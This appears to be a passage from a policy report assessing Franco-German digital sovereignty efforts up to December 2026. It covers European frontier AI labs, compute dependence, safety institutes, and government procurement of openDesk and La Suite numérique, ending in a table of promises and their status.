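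Sweden has the same GDPR as Germany but attracts far more venture capital per person, and it produced Spotify and Klarna. The shared law can't explain this difference, although the two countries' authorities may apply it differently. The difference could come from Swedish pension savings, which put more money into shares, or from Sweden's small home market, which leads small companies to plan for foreign markets early. Factors other than the GDPR therefore matter a great deal, but the GDPR may still harm firms in both countries.

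Macron blamed market fragmentation when he called for one market of 450 million consumers. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of 44 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. Economists infer these figures from how much less Europeans trade across borders than within them, so the figures partly reflect differences in language and taste. A German software company that wants French customers needs French-speaking support staff regardless of the law. It may also have to deal with different tax, employment and company law, which common EU rules would make easier. Removing such legal barriers can require more EU legislation, because one European rule may replace 27 national ones.

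France and Germany seem to accept that digital regulation is only one cause of European firms' difficulties. The Franco-German Ministerial Council also asked for deeper capital markets and fewer barriers in the single market, and launched a network for financing growing start-ups. It described adopting "EU Inc.", a proposed EU-wide company form, by the end of 2026 as "key".

In the cloud market, customer demand matters at least as much as looser rules or stricter enforcement. Cloudwatt and Numergy had public money and operated before the GDPR, but still failed to find enough buyers. Neither lighter data rules nor a right to switch from Amazon would have made their services better.

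## Whether Europe can build leading AI models of its own

In Berlin, France and Germany promised a "world-leading environment" for frontier AI without giving it a budget or a deadline. The two projects that have come closest to keeping that promise are a non-profit laboratory that several governments are setting up together and a separate competition that the German innovation agency SPRIND is running for new AI companies. Both have far smaller budgets than a leading American developer, so they are meant to find new kinds of AI model instead of copying existing ones.

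### The joint laboratory

The two governments and the European Commission announced the European Frontier AI initiative in November 2025. They wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. The plan was for it to hand successful projects to investors once "private capital can take over", as quoted in *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that supports the plan. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that thirty top researchers were backing the laboratory by January, and the organisers planned to launch it in late March.

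They missed that date by eight months. In July the Franco-German Ministerial Council was still planning the initiative's legal structure and expected an unnamed third member state to join before the end of the summer. France and Germany would need a third state to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, the legal form they had already chosen for the digital commons, because EU law requires at least three members.

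On 2 December 2026 European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists seven founding states: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. It doesn't mention the earlier initiative or say who joined third, but the two have the same abbreviation, non-profit form and main backers, so they are almost certainly the same project with "Frontier" changed to "Future".

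EFAI is for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, its early priorities include AI that carries out tasks by itself, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change.

EFAI is to start with more than one billion euros. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have committed 800 million of this over five years, or 160 million a year. The member states also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, equal to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. Meta needed about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the best open models of 2024. The planned GPU hours would therefore cover three training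 runs of that size a year, but leading developers now train models with much more computing power.

The consortium still needs official approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the Berlin summit.

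OpenAI started similarly in 2015, as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It received only about $130 million in donations, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it needed far more money for computing. Governments back EFAI, which may make its funding more reliable, but it could face the same choice if one of its ideas works and becomes expensive to develop.

### SPRIND's competition

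SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, started its Next Frontier AI Challenge independently of EFAI. The challenge aims to create at least three European frontier laboratories, according to SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026). Its rules exclude gradual improvements to existing designs, and each team had to propose a way to improve at least tenfold on one essential measure, such as how much data or energy its system needs.

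In July 2026, a ten-member jury chose ten teams from applicants in more than 30 countries. The jury included SAP's chief technology officer and a former Microsoft vice-president. SPRIND (2026) sets out three stages over 24 months, with fewer teams and larger grants at each stage.

| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, until February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
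| Second | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, until autumn 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |
| Whole competition | | €26.5 million | €124.5 million |

SPRIND rounds the total up to 125 million euros. If it pays every grant in full, the three finalists will receive almost two-thirds of the money. Of the other teams, four will receive 3 million euros each and three will receive 11 million each.

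One team is training a model on the internal settings of other neural networks instead of on text or images. Others work on robots, systems that learn continuously, or live measurements from machines. Most of these ideas will probably fail, which is normal for such research and a good reason to fund them in stages.

Four of the ten teams are from Britain or Switzerland. If a British team won, its company would not automatically count as European under the Franco-German joint paper, whose criteria include a head office in the EU or a trusted partner country. SPRIND takes no shares in the teams, so the founders keep control, but SPRIND won't have a shareholder's vote if a winner wants to sell itself to Google, as DeepMind did.

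### What a leading American laboratory spends

OpenAI spent 6.7 billion dollars on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to the technology news site The Information. That is about 37 million dollars a day. At that rate, OpenAI would spend SPRIND's two-year budget in four days and one team's first grant in a little over two hours.

The comparison makes the competition look weaker than it is, because a small team can test an idea without training a huge model or serving hundreds of millions of users. The gap becomes a problem when an idea works and the team has to test it at full scale. CFG cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. It also says the cost of developing them grows 3.5-fold every year.

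After the competition, SPRIND wants to help the three winners raise up to one billion euros each, according to *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026). If a frontier model costs one billion euros in 2027 and the trend continues, one will cost 3.5 billion in 2028. A winner that raised the full billion in autumn 2028 could pay for less than a third of one. It could compete only if its tenfold improvement also held for large models, or if it built something that needed less computing power.

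### Mistral and the other European developers

Mistral is the European company closest to competing with the American developers in general-purpose AI. It raised three billion euros in September 2026 at a valuation of more than 21 billion, up from nearly 12 billion a year earlier. South Korea's Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission backs, led the investment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The valuation reflects investors' confidence in Mistral's future profits, but it is weak evidence of how good its models are.

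Mistral's revenue is growing fast from a low base. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times that sales were running at more than 400 million dollars a year, 20 times as much as a year before. OpenAI had reached about 20 billion dollars a year by the end of 2025, about 50 times as much as Mistral. Both figures come from the companies themselves and have probably grown since.

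The gap in computing power is also wide. In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced a French computing site that would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at its site in Memphis. Mistral now rents out some of its computing power, so not all of its chips are available for training its own models.

Mistral has been competitive among open models, which anyone can download, but behind the overall leaders. On LMArena, a public ranking, users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. When Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, it entered the ranking in sixth place among open models, behind several Chinese ones. The best closed American models ranked higher still. That result is a year old, and Mistral has since released Medium 3.5 and Small 4. But the title of its September announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight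 AI the technology frontier*, presents the frontier as a goal rather than the company's present position.

Some European companies do better in narrower fields. Black Forest Labs' image models have ranked among the best in the world in similar blind tests. Three young companies have raised unusually large sums for new approaches. AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence in London $1.1 billion, and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, $650 million. Johannes Otterbach of SPRIND says they have disproved the "myth" that Europe can't raise such amounts, but that Europe needs thirty companies like them, with European majorities among the shareholders. The three have much less to show in products so far.

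Lists of European AI champions often mix companies that do very different things. In *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026), Lennart Kuhn of the German research centre DFKI names Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha as innovative German firms, along with Langdock, which gives companies access to other developers' models. Langdock can be useful and profitable without making Europe less dependent on American models.

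### American chips in European models

If Washington stopped Nvidia's deliveries to Europe, Mistral's customers could keep using its existing models, but Mistral would have trouble training and selling the next generation. The damage would therefore build up over months and years, whereas the order against Anthropic took effect in an evening.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have let companies in France, Germany and eight other EU countries buy advanced AI chips almost freely, but limited sales to the rest of the EU. The limits would have applied to Poland and Luxembourg, both now founding members of EFAI. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, but a future president could bring it back.

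Developers also depend on Nvidia's software. Many have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips, and need time to adapt them to another maker's chips. European public buyers have started to spread their orders among chipmakers. LUMI AI, a supercomputer costing 387.8 million euros, will run entirely on AMD processors from 2027, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. This gives Europe some protection against high prices and long waits at Nvidia, but not against American export controls, since AMD is also American.

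The same is true of the EU's planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, worth 30 billion euros in total. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about one billion had been committed and that "the chips remain American". The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the chips, while leaving room for European suppliers. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the centres could open within 18 months of signing their contracts, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. On that schedule, European developers would have access to more computing power by about the second half of 2028, but would be no less dependent on American chips.

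### Catching up at the frontier

One argument for building models as good as the American ones is security. Anthropic's best models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and in June 2026 the US government cut Europeans off from them. A country without such a model has to defend its hospitals and power grids with weaker tools than an attacker may have. According to Kaufmann, German interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said that those who don't help shape the technology "could very quickly end up among the victims".

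Supporters of this strategy want Europe to move quickly. An EU envoy said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If that is right, most of Europe's plans are too late. EFAI will need about half of that time just to open, and the gigafactories will probably open after the deadline.

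The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best evidence that a latecomer can catch up. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took only 2.8 million GPU hours, and the model was roughly as good as leading American chat models of that year. EFAI's planned computing time would cover about 35 such runs a year. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so the total computing time was much higher. Still, reproducing a known result usually takes fewer resources than achieving it first.

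A European company whose models are a few months behind the best can still protect customers from a cut-off, because a hospital that loses access to the best model can switch to the European one. But the company will struggle to win customers while the best model is available, so it needs either patient investors or a state willing to buy a product that isn't the best.

### Skipping to a new kind of model

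SPRIND wants to avoid that race. Jano Costard, who runs its competitions, argues that Europe would stay "five years behind" if it merely repeated the leading laboratories' work from five years ago. If the next important kind of AI works differently from language models, the American companies' experience may help them less, and a small European team could start almost level with them.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, made better use of it than Google and released ChatGPT five years later. Investors in AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are betting that something similar could happen again.

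The same example shows the weakness of the strategy, which is that the inventor of a method doesn't necessarily profit from it. EFAI wants to base its work on open science, so Google and OpenAI will be able to read its results and try them on far more chips. American companies are also researching world models and robots. A European team would need a head start long enough to build a product and enough money to stay independent.

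The strategy is easier to defend as a use of public money. SPRIND's 125 million euros would hardly help Mistral catch up with OpenAI, but the money can pay for ten serious experiments. If one of them leads to a large European company, the competition will have been cheap. Governments shouldn't count on such a company, though, when they decide which AI their hospitals will use in 2029.

### Industrial uses and open models

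SAP's chief executive argued in Berlin that Europe should use AI in the industries where it is already strong, and most of the new public plans follow that advice. Nineteen EU countries are backing a joint project on industrial AI. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) puts the sum at more than ten billion euros, about ten times EFAI's starting budget. The project is an "important project of common European interest" (IPCEI), a category for which EU rules let governments give companies more generous subsidies.

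France and Germany promised in July to find model projects for it in strategic industries, including carmaking. A Franco-German group of researchers and companies had already given them proposals in a report that covers fields such as health, energy and farming, according to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. DFKI and the French institute Inria agreed in June to found a joint AI centre, separate from EFAI. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) says that a "Project Factory" there will turn joint research into prototypes that companies can develop into products.

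On 3 December 2026, eight companies, including Airbus, BMW and Mistral, agreed to work together on AI projects that could yield up to 150 billion euros a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). This figure is a forecast of benefits, not an investment commitment. Macron, who announced the plan with the Dutch prime minister, said that "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

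The argument for industrial AI is that factories, hospitals and laboratories have data that American developers can't collect from the internet. Researchers in Freiburg reported in Nature in January 2025 that TabPFN, their model for tables of numbers, made better predictions than established methods on data sets with up to 10,000 entries. Many businesses need such predictions, and the researchers led the world in this task without a giant language model.

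But a specialised model can lose its advantage. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model trained largely on financial texts. Later that year, researchers found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several financial tasks. Europe's advantage is therefore safest where the data is private and very different from ordinary text, such as turbine measurements, and much less safe for contracts or customer letters, which general models already handle well.

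Open models fit this strategy because a company can download them, adapt them with its own data and run them on its own machines. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can then switch them off remotely. Kuhn thinks that European providers such as Mistral can compete on control over data and infrastructure even if they don't overtake the Americans soon. This argument is convincing for a manufacturer that fears losing its designs or its supplier, but less so for a company that only wants the best answer at the lowest price.

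This strategy has the strongest evidence of the three and can produce results before 2028. It doesn't solve the security problem, however, because a model that predicts when a turbine will fail can't find weaknesses in a ministry's software. Europe would still need access to a strong general model for that.

### The French and German safety institutes

For now, European governments have to judge the risks of leading models that foreign companies build. AI safety institutes test, for example, whether a model would help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous substance, and whether its safeguards work. Governments that can run these tests themselves don't have to rely on the developer's claims.

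Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the two countries signed a cooperation agreement in July 2026, when France already had an AI safety institute, INESIA, and Germany had just established its own, DE-AISI. The institutes are to exchange knowledge and build their skills together, and the governments want to contribute to wider European work. Their ministers did not announce a budget or a first joint test in the conclusions of the July meeting.

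The agreement makes sense because few people know how to test such models, and the two new institutes would otherwise compete to hire them. But outside testers can examine a closed model thoroughly only if the developer gives them good access, preferably before release. The European Commission can demand information and access from developers under the AI Act, whereas the two institutes depend on the Commission or on the developers' cooperation. A European laboratory would probably give them access more readily, but testing the American models is a higher priority because those are the most capable ones Europeans use.

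## What the two governments have bought since

A government can change what it buys for its own offices much sooner than it can set up a new AI laboratory, which takes years. Merz promised to make the state an anchor customer for European suppliers, and Macron wanted European preference to start with public procurement. Office software is the easiest place to check whether they meant it, because nearly every civil servant uses it and the German government has had to answer detailed parliamentary questions about it.

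### openDesk and the three-year pledge

openDesk is a set of open-source programs for email, calendars, documents, file storage, chat, video calls and project management. A civil servant opens all of them through one web portal. Most of the programs existed before. Nextcloud stores the files, for example, and Open-Xchange handles the email. The state-owned company ZenDiS makes the parts work together and issues the licences. openDesk can replace Microsoft 365 but not Windows, so an office that adopts it may still depend on Microsoft for its operating system.

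Merz's three-year promise of sovereign workplaces comes from the government's modernisation agenda, which is less demanding than his words in Berlin. The agenda requires only that a sovereign alternative be available to federal offices within 36 months, according to the Bundestag's *Entwicklung und Finanzierung des Zentrums für Digitale Souveränität der Öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2026), which contains a written government answer from April. The government could therefore keep the promise in autumn 2028 even if most civil servants still use Microsoft Word.

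The federal government and the states have also set an earlier deadline, 31 March 2027, for ZenDiS to have a hardened version of openDesk. It must meet federal security standards, serve more users at once, and improve on accessibility and data protection.

German federal offices had 7,916 openDesk licences at the end of 2025 and 8,756 in April 2026, of which 8,475 were in regular use. At that pace they would have about 17,000 by the end of 2028, but the broad rollout had not begun in April. The government was still testing openDesk, with tests due to run until the end of June, and working on a schedule for the rest of the administration.

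By comparison, the ministries' figures in the Bundestag's *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026) add up to about 473,000 federal workplaces with Microsoft licences at the end of 2025. That is 56 for every workplace that used openDesk. Most openDesk users also had Microsoft, since no federal office used openDesk as its only office software. The government couldn't tell the Bundestag how many workplaces had replaced Microsoft with openDesk. Wildberger's ministry had about 70 openDesk licences in addition to its standard Microsoft Office.

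More than half of the Microsoft workplaces belong to the armed forces. Their IT company signed a seven-year framework contract with ZenDiS in April 2025, but at the end of that year the defence ministry reported no alternatives except 30 Apple computers. The Foreign Office reported 12,030 workplaces that use only alternative software, so a ministry can work without Microsoft. These workplaces run LibreOffice and versions of Debian Linux, free programs that are much older than openDesk.

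The digital ministry's management may be part of the problem. In August 2026 the Federal Audit Office found that the ministry was repeating known mistakes and still lacked common standards and a project-management tool (Meister, 2026, *Digitalminister Wildberger wiederholt alte Fehler*). The auditors examined the ministry's flagship digitalisation work, so their criticism doesn't show that the openDesk programme in particular is badly run.

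### What the federal government pays for software

The federal administration spent 481.4 million euros on Microsoft licences in 2025, up from 347.7 million in 2024 and 274.1 million in 2023, according to Kipker's *Microsoft Dependency*. That is a rise of 76 percent in two years. Other official figures are much lower. For 2024, heise's *Digital sovereignty* lists about 204 million euros in spending on Microsoft: 80 million for permanent licences, 40 million for subscriptions and 84 million for other services and products.

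The government gave parliament a third set of figures in the Bundestag's *Zum Einkauf von IT-Gütern im Bereich des Bundes* (2026), this time for software from every supplier. The ministries also reported separately what they paid for licences in 2025, which makes a fourth set.

| Figure, in millions of euros | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft licences | 274.1 | 347.7 | 481.4 |
| Microsoft licences and services | 198 | 204.5 | – |
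| All software, including maintenance | 680 | 616 | 602.5 |
| All licences, as reported by the ministries | – | – | 629 |

These figures are inconsistent. Of the 602.5 million euros spent on all software in 2025, 240 million went on maintenance and support. That leaves 362.5 million for licences and one-off purchases from every supplier, which is less than the 481.4 million for Microsoft licences alone. Officials may have booked some licences as maintenance in one count but not the other. Both series for Microsoft rose between 2023 and 2024, so the federal government almost certainly paid the company more, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

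A central office for software licences could have resolved this. The government planned one but never staffed it, so one official does a reduced version of the work alongside another job, according to the Bundestag document.

The government also doesn't know how much of its software spending goes to European companies, and it said that working this out would take too much effort. It told the Bundestag that 46 percent of its software products come from American makers and 41 percent from makers in the EU, and that 13 percent of its software is open source. But these are shares of products, so a small drawing program counts as much as Windows. Jarzombek had named a larger market share for European products as the measure of the summit's success, but the government can't apply that measure to its own purchases.

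Microsoft announced higher prices for its office licences from 1 July 2026. The defence ministry expected to pay 27 percent more, and two food-research institutes about 40 percent more. The central federal IT provider, which serves most ministries, expected no increase in the short term because its contracts were still running.

When asked what it would do if US sanctions led Microsoft to block officials' accounts, the German government pointed to the Bundesclient, its standard computer setup, which it wants to provide to 240,000 employees by 2032. The Bundesclient doesn't rely on Microsoft's cloud, so the government says outsiders can't lock its Windows accounts. This would protect German officials from what happened to the prosecutor in The Hague, but not from higher prices or from Microsoft withholding updates. The digital ministry added that it doesn't know how the other ministries have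 built their existing systems.

Microsoft is only one of many American suppliers. Under framework contracts, the armed forces can order up to 589 million euros' worth of network equipment and services from Cisco over seven years, and they spent about 58 million of that in 2025. Another contract, worth up to 121.5 million euros over three years, is for Linkerd, a program that manages connections between the parts of a large software system. Linkerd is open source, but the company behind it, Buoyant, is American, so a ministry can follow an open-source policy and still be paying an American supplier.

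German law already directs federal offices to give priority to open-source software. Yet in 2025 they commissioned only 109 of 464 new software developments, or 23 percent, entirely as open source, according to a sum of the figures the ministries gave the Bundestag. The environment ministry commissioned 33 of its 40 that way, and the finance ministry none of its 25. These figures count contracts, not money, so a few large projects could make the open-source share of spending higher or lower.

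### openDesk's other customers

The federal government holds only a small share of the licences for its own product, openDesk. ZenDiS had issued licences for more than 200,000 workplaces by October 2026, according to WinFuture's *OpenDesk* (2026), which draws on a report in Handelsblatt. The federal licences counted in April equal about 4 percent of that total. Interest grew quickly after the International Criminal Court chose openDesk in autumn 2025, and the Swiss army also chose it in July 2026.

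ZenDiS couldn't meet demand and turned away most of the organisations that enquired over the past year. It has since handed sales, installation and maintenance to private partners, including B1 Systems and Schwarz Digits. Deutsche Telekom and Ionos also want to join. This is close to what Merz hoped for, since a product the state paid for now brings business to European companies. But the government was partly responsible for ZenDiS's lack of capacity. Parliament's budget committee had asked it in November 2024 to pass 34 million euros of unspent money to ZenDiS, and it didn't, according to the Left party deputies who questioned the government.

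Many of the 200,000 workplaces don't use openDesk every day. The Schwarz Group, which sells it, has so far kept it only as a fallback. Pamela Krosta-Hartl, who runs ZenDiS, says in IT Reseller's *OpenDesk startet im Schweizer Channel durch* (2026) that most customers move step by step, often waiting until their contracts run out, while others first build an emergency system with openDesk. An emergency system is sensible, because when faults disrupted Microsoft 365 for a total of 38 hours in mid-November 2026, an office with a second system could have gone on sending email. But a fallback doesn't reduce what the office pays Microsoft, and staff who have never worked with it will be slow when they need it.

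Large public bodies are considering the same approach. The federal pension insurer and the Federal Employment Agency finished a joint test with ZenDiS in July 2026, according to a notice on ZenDiS's *openDesk at FOSDEM 2025* page, and a consultation on using openDesk as an emergency workplace was due to start in August.

Among the German states, Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest. *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports that the state moved its administration's email to open-source software in early October 2025. Its digital ministry expected to save more than 15 million euros in licence fees in 2026, while the conversion would cost 9 million that year. If those figures hold, the savings will cover that cost in about seven months. However, the ministry has an interest in presenting its project well, and the calculation leaves out the time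 staff lose while learning new programs.

Bavaria has spent 360 million euros on Microsoft and similar suppliers, according to WinFuture's *Cloud-Act-Risiko* (2026), which also reports calls for the German cartel office to step in. The federal government can't tell Bavaria what to buy, but it could make openDesk easier to get. When ZenDiS began in 2022, the plan was for the states to become co-owners later, which would let them buy from it directly. By April 2026 the government had still not admitted them. Until it does, they have to buy through a cooperative that adds about 2 percent to the price.

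### France: La Suite numérique and Visio

La Suite numérique, the French counterpart of openDesk, includes Tchap for messages, Visio for video calls and Docs for collaborative writing. France's central digital directorate, DINUM, develops much of it with its own programmers, whereas ZenDiS mostly combines products from private companies.

The French government has also been firmer about using it. In January 2026 it announced that Visio would replace Zoom, Microsoft Teams and similar services throughout the central administration by 2027, whereas Germany has promised only that an alternative will exist. Visio had about 40,000 regular users at the time of the announcement, and the French government was extending it to 200,000 employees.

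The French government expects to save one million euros a year for every 100,000 people who switch to Visio, or ten euros a person each year. Control is a better reason for the switch than such a small saving. Visio runs in the data centres of Outscale, which holds the SecNumCloud security qualification and is a subsidiary of the French software company Dassault Systèmes.

However, a state that writes its own software isn't an anchor customer. Several French companies sell video-call and office programs, and some complained that the government was competing with them instead of buying from them. Outscale gets a hosting order, but a French maker of video software loses its most obvious customer. Germany's approach spreads more of the money among private suppliers, but ZenDiS has to coordinate eight firms.

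In April 2026 DINUM said it would move its own computers from Windows to Linux. It employs only a few hundred people, so the effect on Microsoft is tiny. The more important step that month was an instruction to every ministry to draw up a plan by the autumn for reducing its dependence on non-European technology. The national health insurance fund also agreed to give 80,000 employees tools from La Suite.

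### French health data and American contracts

France's national health data platform collects records, such as insurance claims, for medical research. The state put it on Microsoft's cloud in 2019, and officials have defended the choice, saying no French provider then offered everything researchers needed. In a report on the state's IT published less than three weeks before the Berlin summit, the Cour des comptes, the French audit court, called for better protection of health data. It also found that ministries made little use of two clouds the state runs for itself.

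In early 2026 the government promised to move the platform to a SecNumCloud-qualified provider by the end of the year. Even if it meets that deadline, the move will come seven years after the original decision. This supports Macron's argument that dependence is hard to undo, though his own government was in office throughout.

Public figures on what the French state pays American suppliers are patchier than the German ones, but individual contracts show that it still buys from them on a large scale. In March 2025 the education ministry signed a framework contract for Microsoft products worth up to 152 million euros over four years. In December 2025, about four weeks after Macron refused to be a vassal, France's domestic intelligence service renewed its contract with the American data-analysis company Palantir for three years. Intelligence data is among the most sensitive a state holds, so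 by the standards France proposed in Berlin, the service should have been among the first to change supplier. It presumably found no European product good enough, which is the exception Macron allowed.

### The consortium for digital commons

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands set up their consortium for digital commons in late 2025, with its seat in Paris. It deals with problems like the one posed by Docs, a text editor that French and German developers worked on together and that is part of both La Suite and openDesk. If each government pays its own programmers to change Docs, the two versions gradually diverge, and both governments pay for the same repairs.

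A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium has its own legal personality, so it can hire staff, sign contracts and apply for EU money. It can maintain one common version for all its members, even if one government loses interest. The founders also want it to advise open-source projects on funding and legal questions, which would help small projects that many public offices use and nobody pays for. However, the consortium can do only as much as its members finance, and France and Germany did not commit a sum to it in Berlin.

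Germany's treatment of openCode, the platform where its authorities publish and exchange software, is discouraging. More than 10,800 people work on over 5,500 public-sector projects there. In April 2026 the government told the Bundestag that ZenDiS had no contract to develop the platform further and that no permanent commission was planned. It asked ZenDiS to find lasting funding for openCode by the end of the year. Shared software rarely has a paying customer, so probably nobody will pay for it if the state doesn't.

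### Google, Amazon and Nvidia in Germany

While federal offices were slowly adding openDesk licences, the German government was encouraging American companies to invest much larger sums. Google announced its investment of 5.5 billion euros on 11 November 2025, a week before the summit. The money covers 2026 to 2029 and includes a new data centre in Dietzenbach, near Frankfurt. The largest investment announced that month came from a European company, Schwarz Digits, which plans to spend twice as much in Lübbenau.

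At the German government's "Invest in Germany" summit in October 2026, Amazon said it would invest 16 billion euros in the country in 2027, and Nvidia promised one billion for German start-ups. These pledges got much of the attention, though they are less than 8 percent of the 225 billion euros that the economy ministry counted from all companies.

The government also agreed on a 300-million-euro cooperation with Nvidia. Its purpose is disputed. *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) reports that the government linked it to Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network for digital manufacturing, and said companies would be able to train industrial AI with their own data. The public broadcaster's news site Tagesschau suggested that the money might subsidise German companies that rent computing power from Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom. *Die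 Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf* (Beckedahl, 2026) calls it a gift to Nvidia for graphics chips.

Beckedahl, who co-wrote the centre's article, concludes that digital sovereignty "is over" and that the government has given it up. He argues that Nvidia will draw the start-ups it finances into its own range of products, much as Blankertz described for Google. He says that Amazon's 16 billion is close to what it has spent in Germany each year, so little of it may be new. Because Amazon also runs warehouses and deliveries, the sum is a poor measure of its spending on cloud computing.

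The government can answer that Merz's dual strategy, which is to use foreign AI models until German ones are ready, also justifies foreign investment. A country short of data centres gains capacity, jobs and tax revenue when Google builds one, and Merz never promised to keep American companies out. Even Beckedahl and his co-author accept that Germany can't do without Nvidia's chips for now, and they don't object to the company investing there. Macron has sought foreign money too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 he announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

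The government is right that foreign investment and sovereignty are compatible in principle. If Amazon builds a data centre near a ministry, the ministry doesn't have to rent servers from it. Investment and sovereignty conflict when they compete for something scarce, such as grid connections around Frankfurt, or when the state adds its own money. The 300 million euros for the Nvidia cooperation is well over twice the entire budget of SPRIND's competition for new European AI laboratories. If Tagesschau's guess is correct, a good part of the Nvidia money will pay for American chips.

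Germany published the joint paper with France in June, helped found EFAI and is still preparing the hardened version of openDesk, so the charge that the policy has ended goes too far. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that the government has been much quicker to welcome American suppliers than to buy from European ones.

### The promises of November 2025 a year later

| Promise | Made by | State in December 2026 |
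|---|---|---|
| Sovereign workplaces in the federal administration within three years | Germany | Behind on use, but not yet due. 8,475 openDesk workplaces in April, none without other office software; hardened version due in March 2027 |
| More open-source tools in public offices | Both | Partly kept. France has set a 2027 deadline for Visio; Germany had no published rollout schedule in April |
| The state as a good customer for European suppliers | Germany | Impossible to verify. The government doesn't record software spending by origin |
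| A common definition and indicators of sovereignty | Both | Kept. The joint paper of June 2026 binds nobody and has no weights or minimum marks |
| Higher protection for the most sensitive data | Both | Open. Parliament and the member states are still working on the Cloud and AI Development Act |
| A 12-month delay to the high-risk AI rules | Both, as a request | Achieved, with 16 months for stand-alone systems |
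| Simpler data-protection rules | Both, as a request | Open. Negotiations were continuing in summer 2026 |
| Tougher competition rules for cloud and AI | Both, as a request | Achieved for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds; no AI investigation named |
| Support for the digital commons consortium | Both | The consortium exists; its results are still to come |
| Introduction of the EU Digital Identity Wallet | Both | Not yet due in Germany, which plans gradual use by 2027 |
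| A world-leading environment for frontier AI | Both | Begun. EFAI launched on 2 December and should start work in spring 2027 |
| A binding agreement with SAP and Mistral by mid-2026 | Both, as an intention | Missed. Germany has signed only a letter of intent |
| More than 12 billion euros of investment | Companies | Mostly under construction in Lübbenau; nobody outside can check the other billion |
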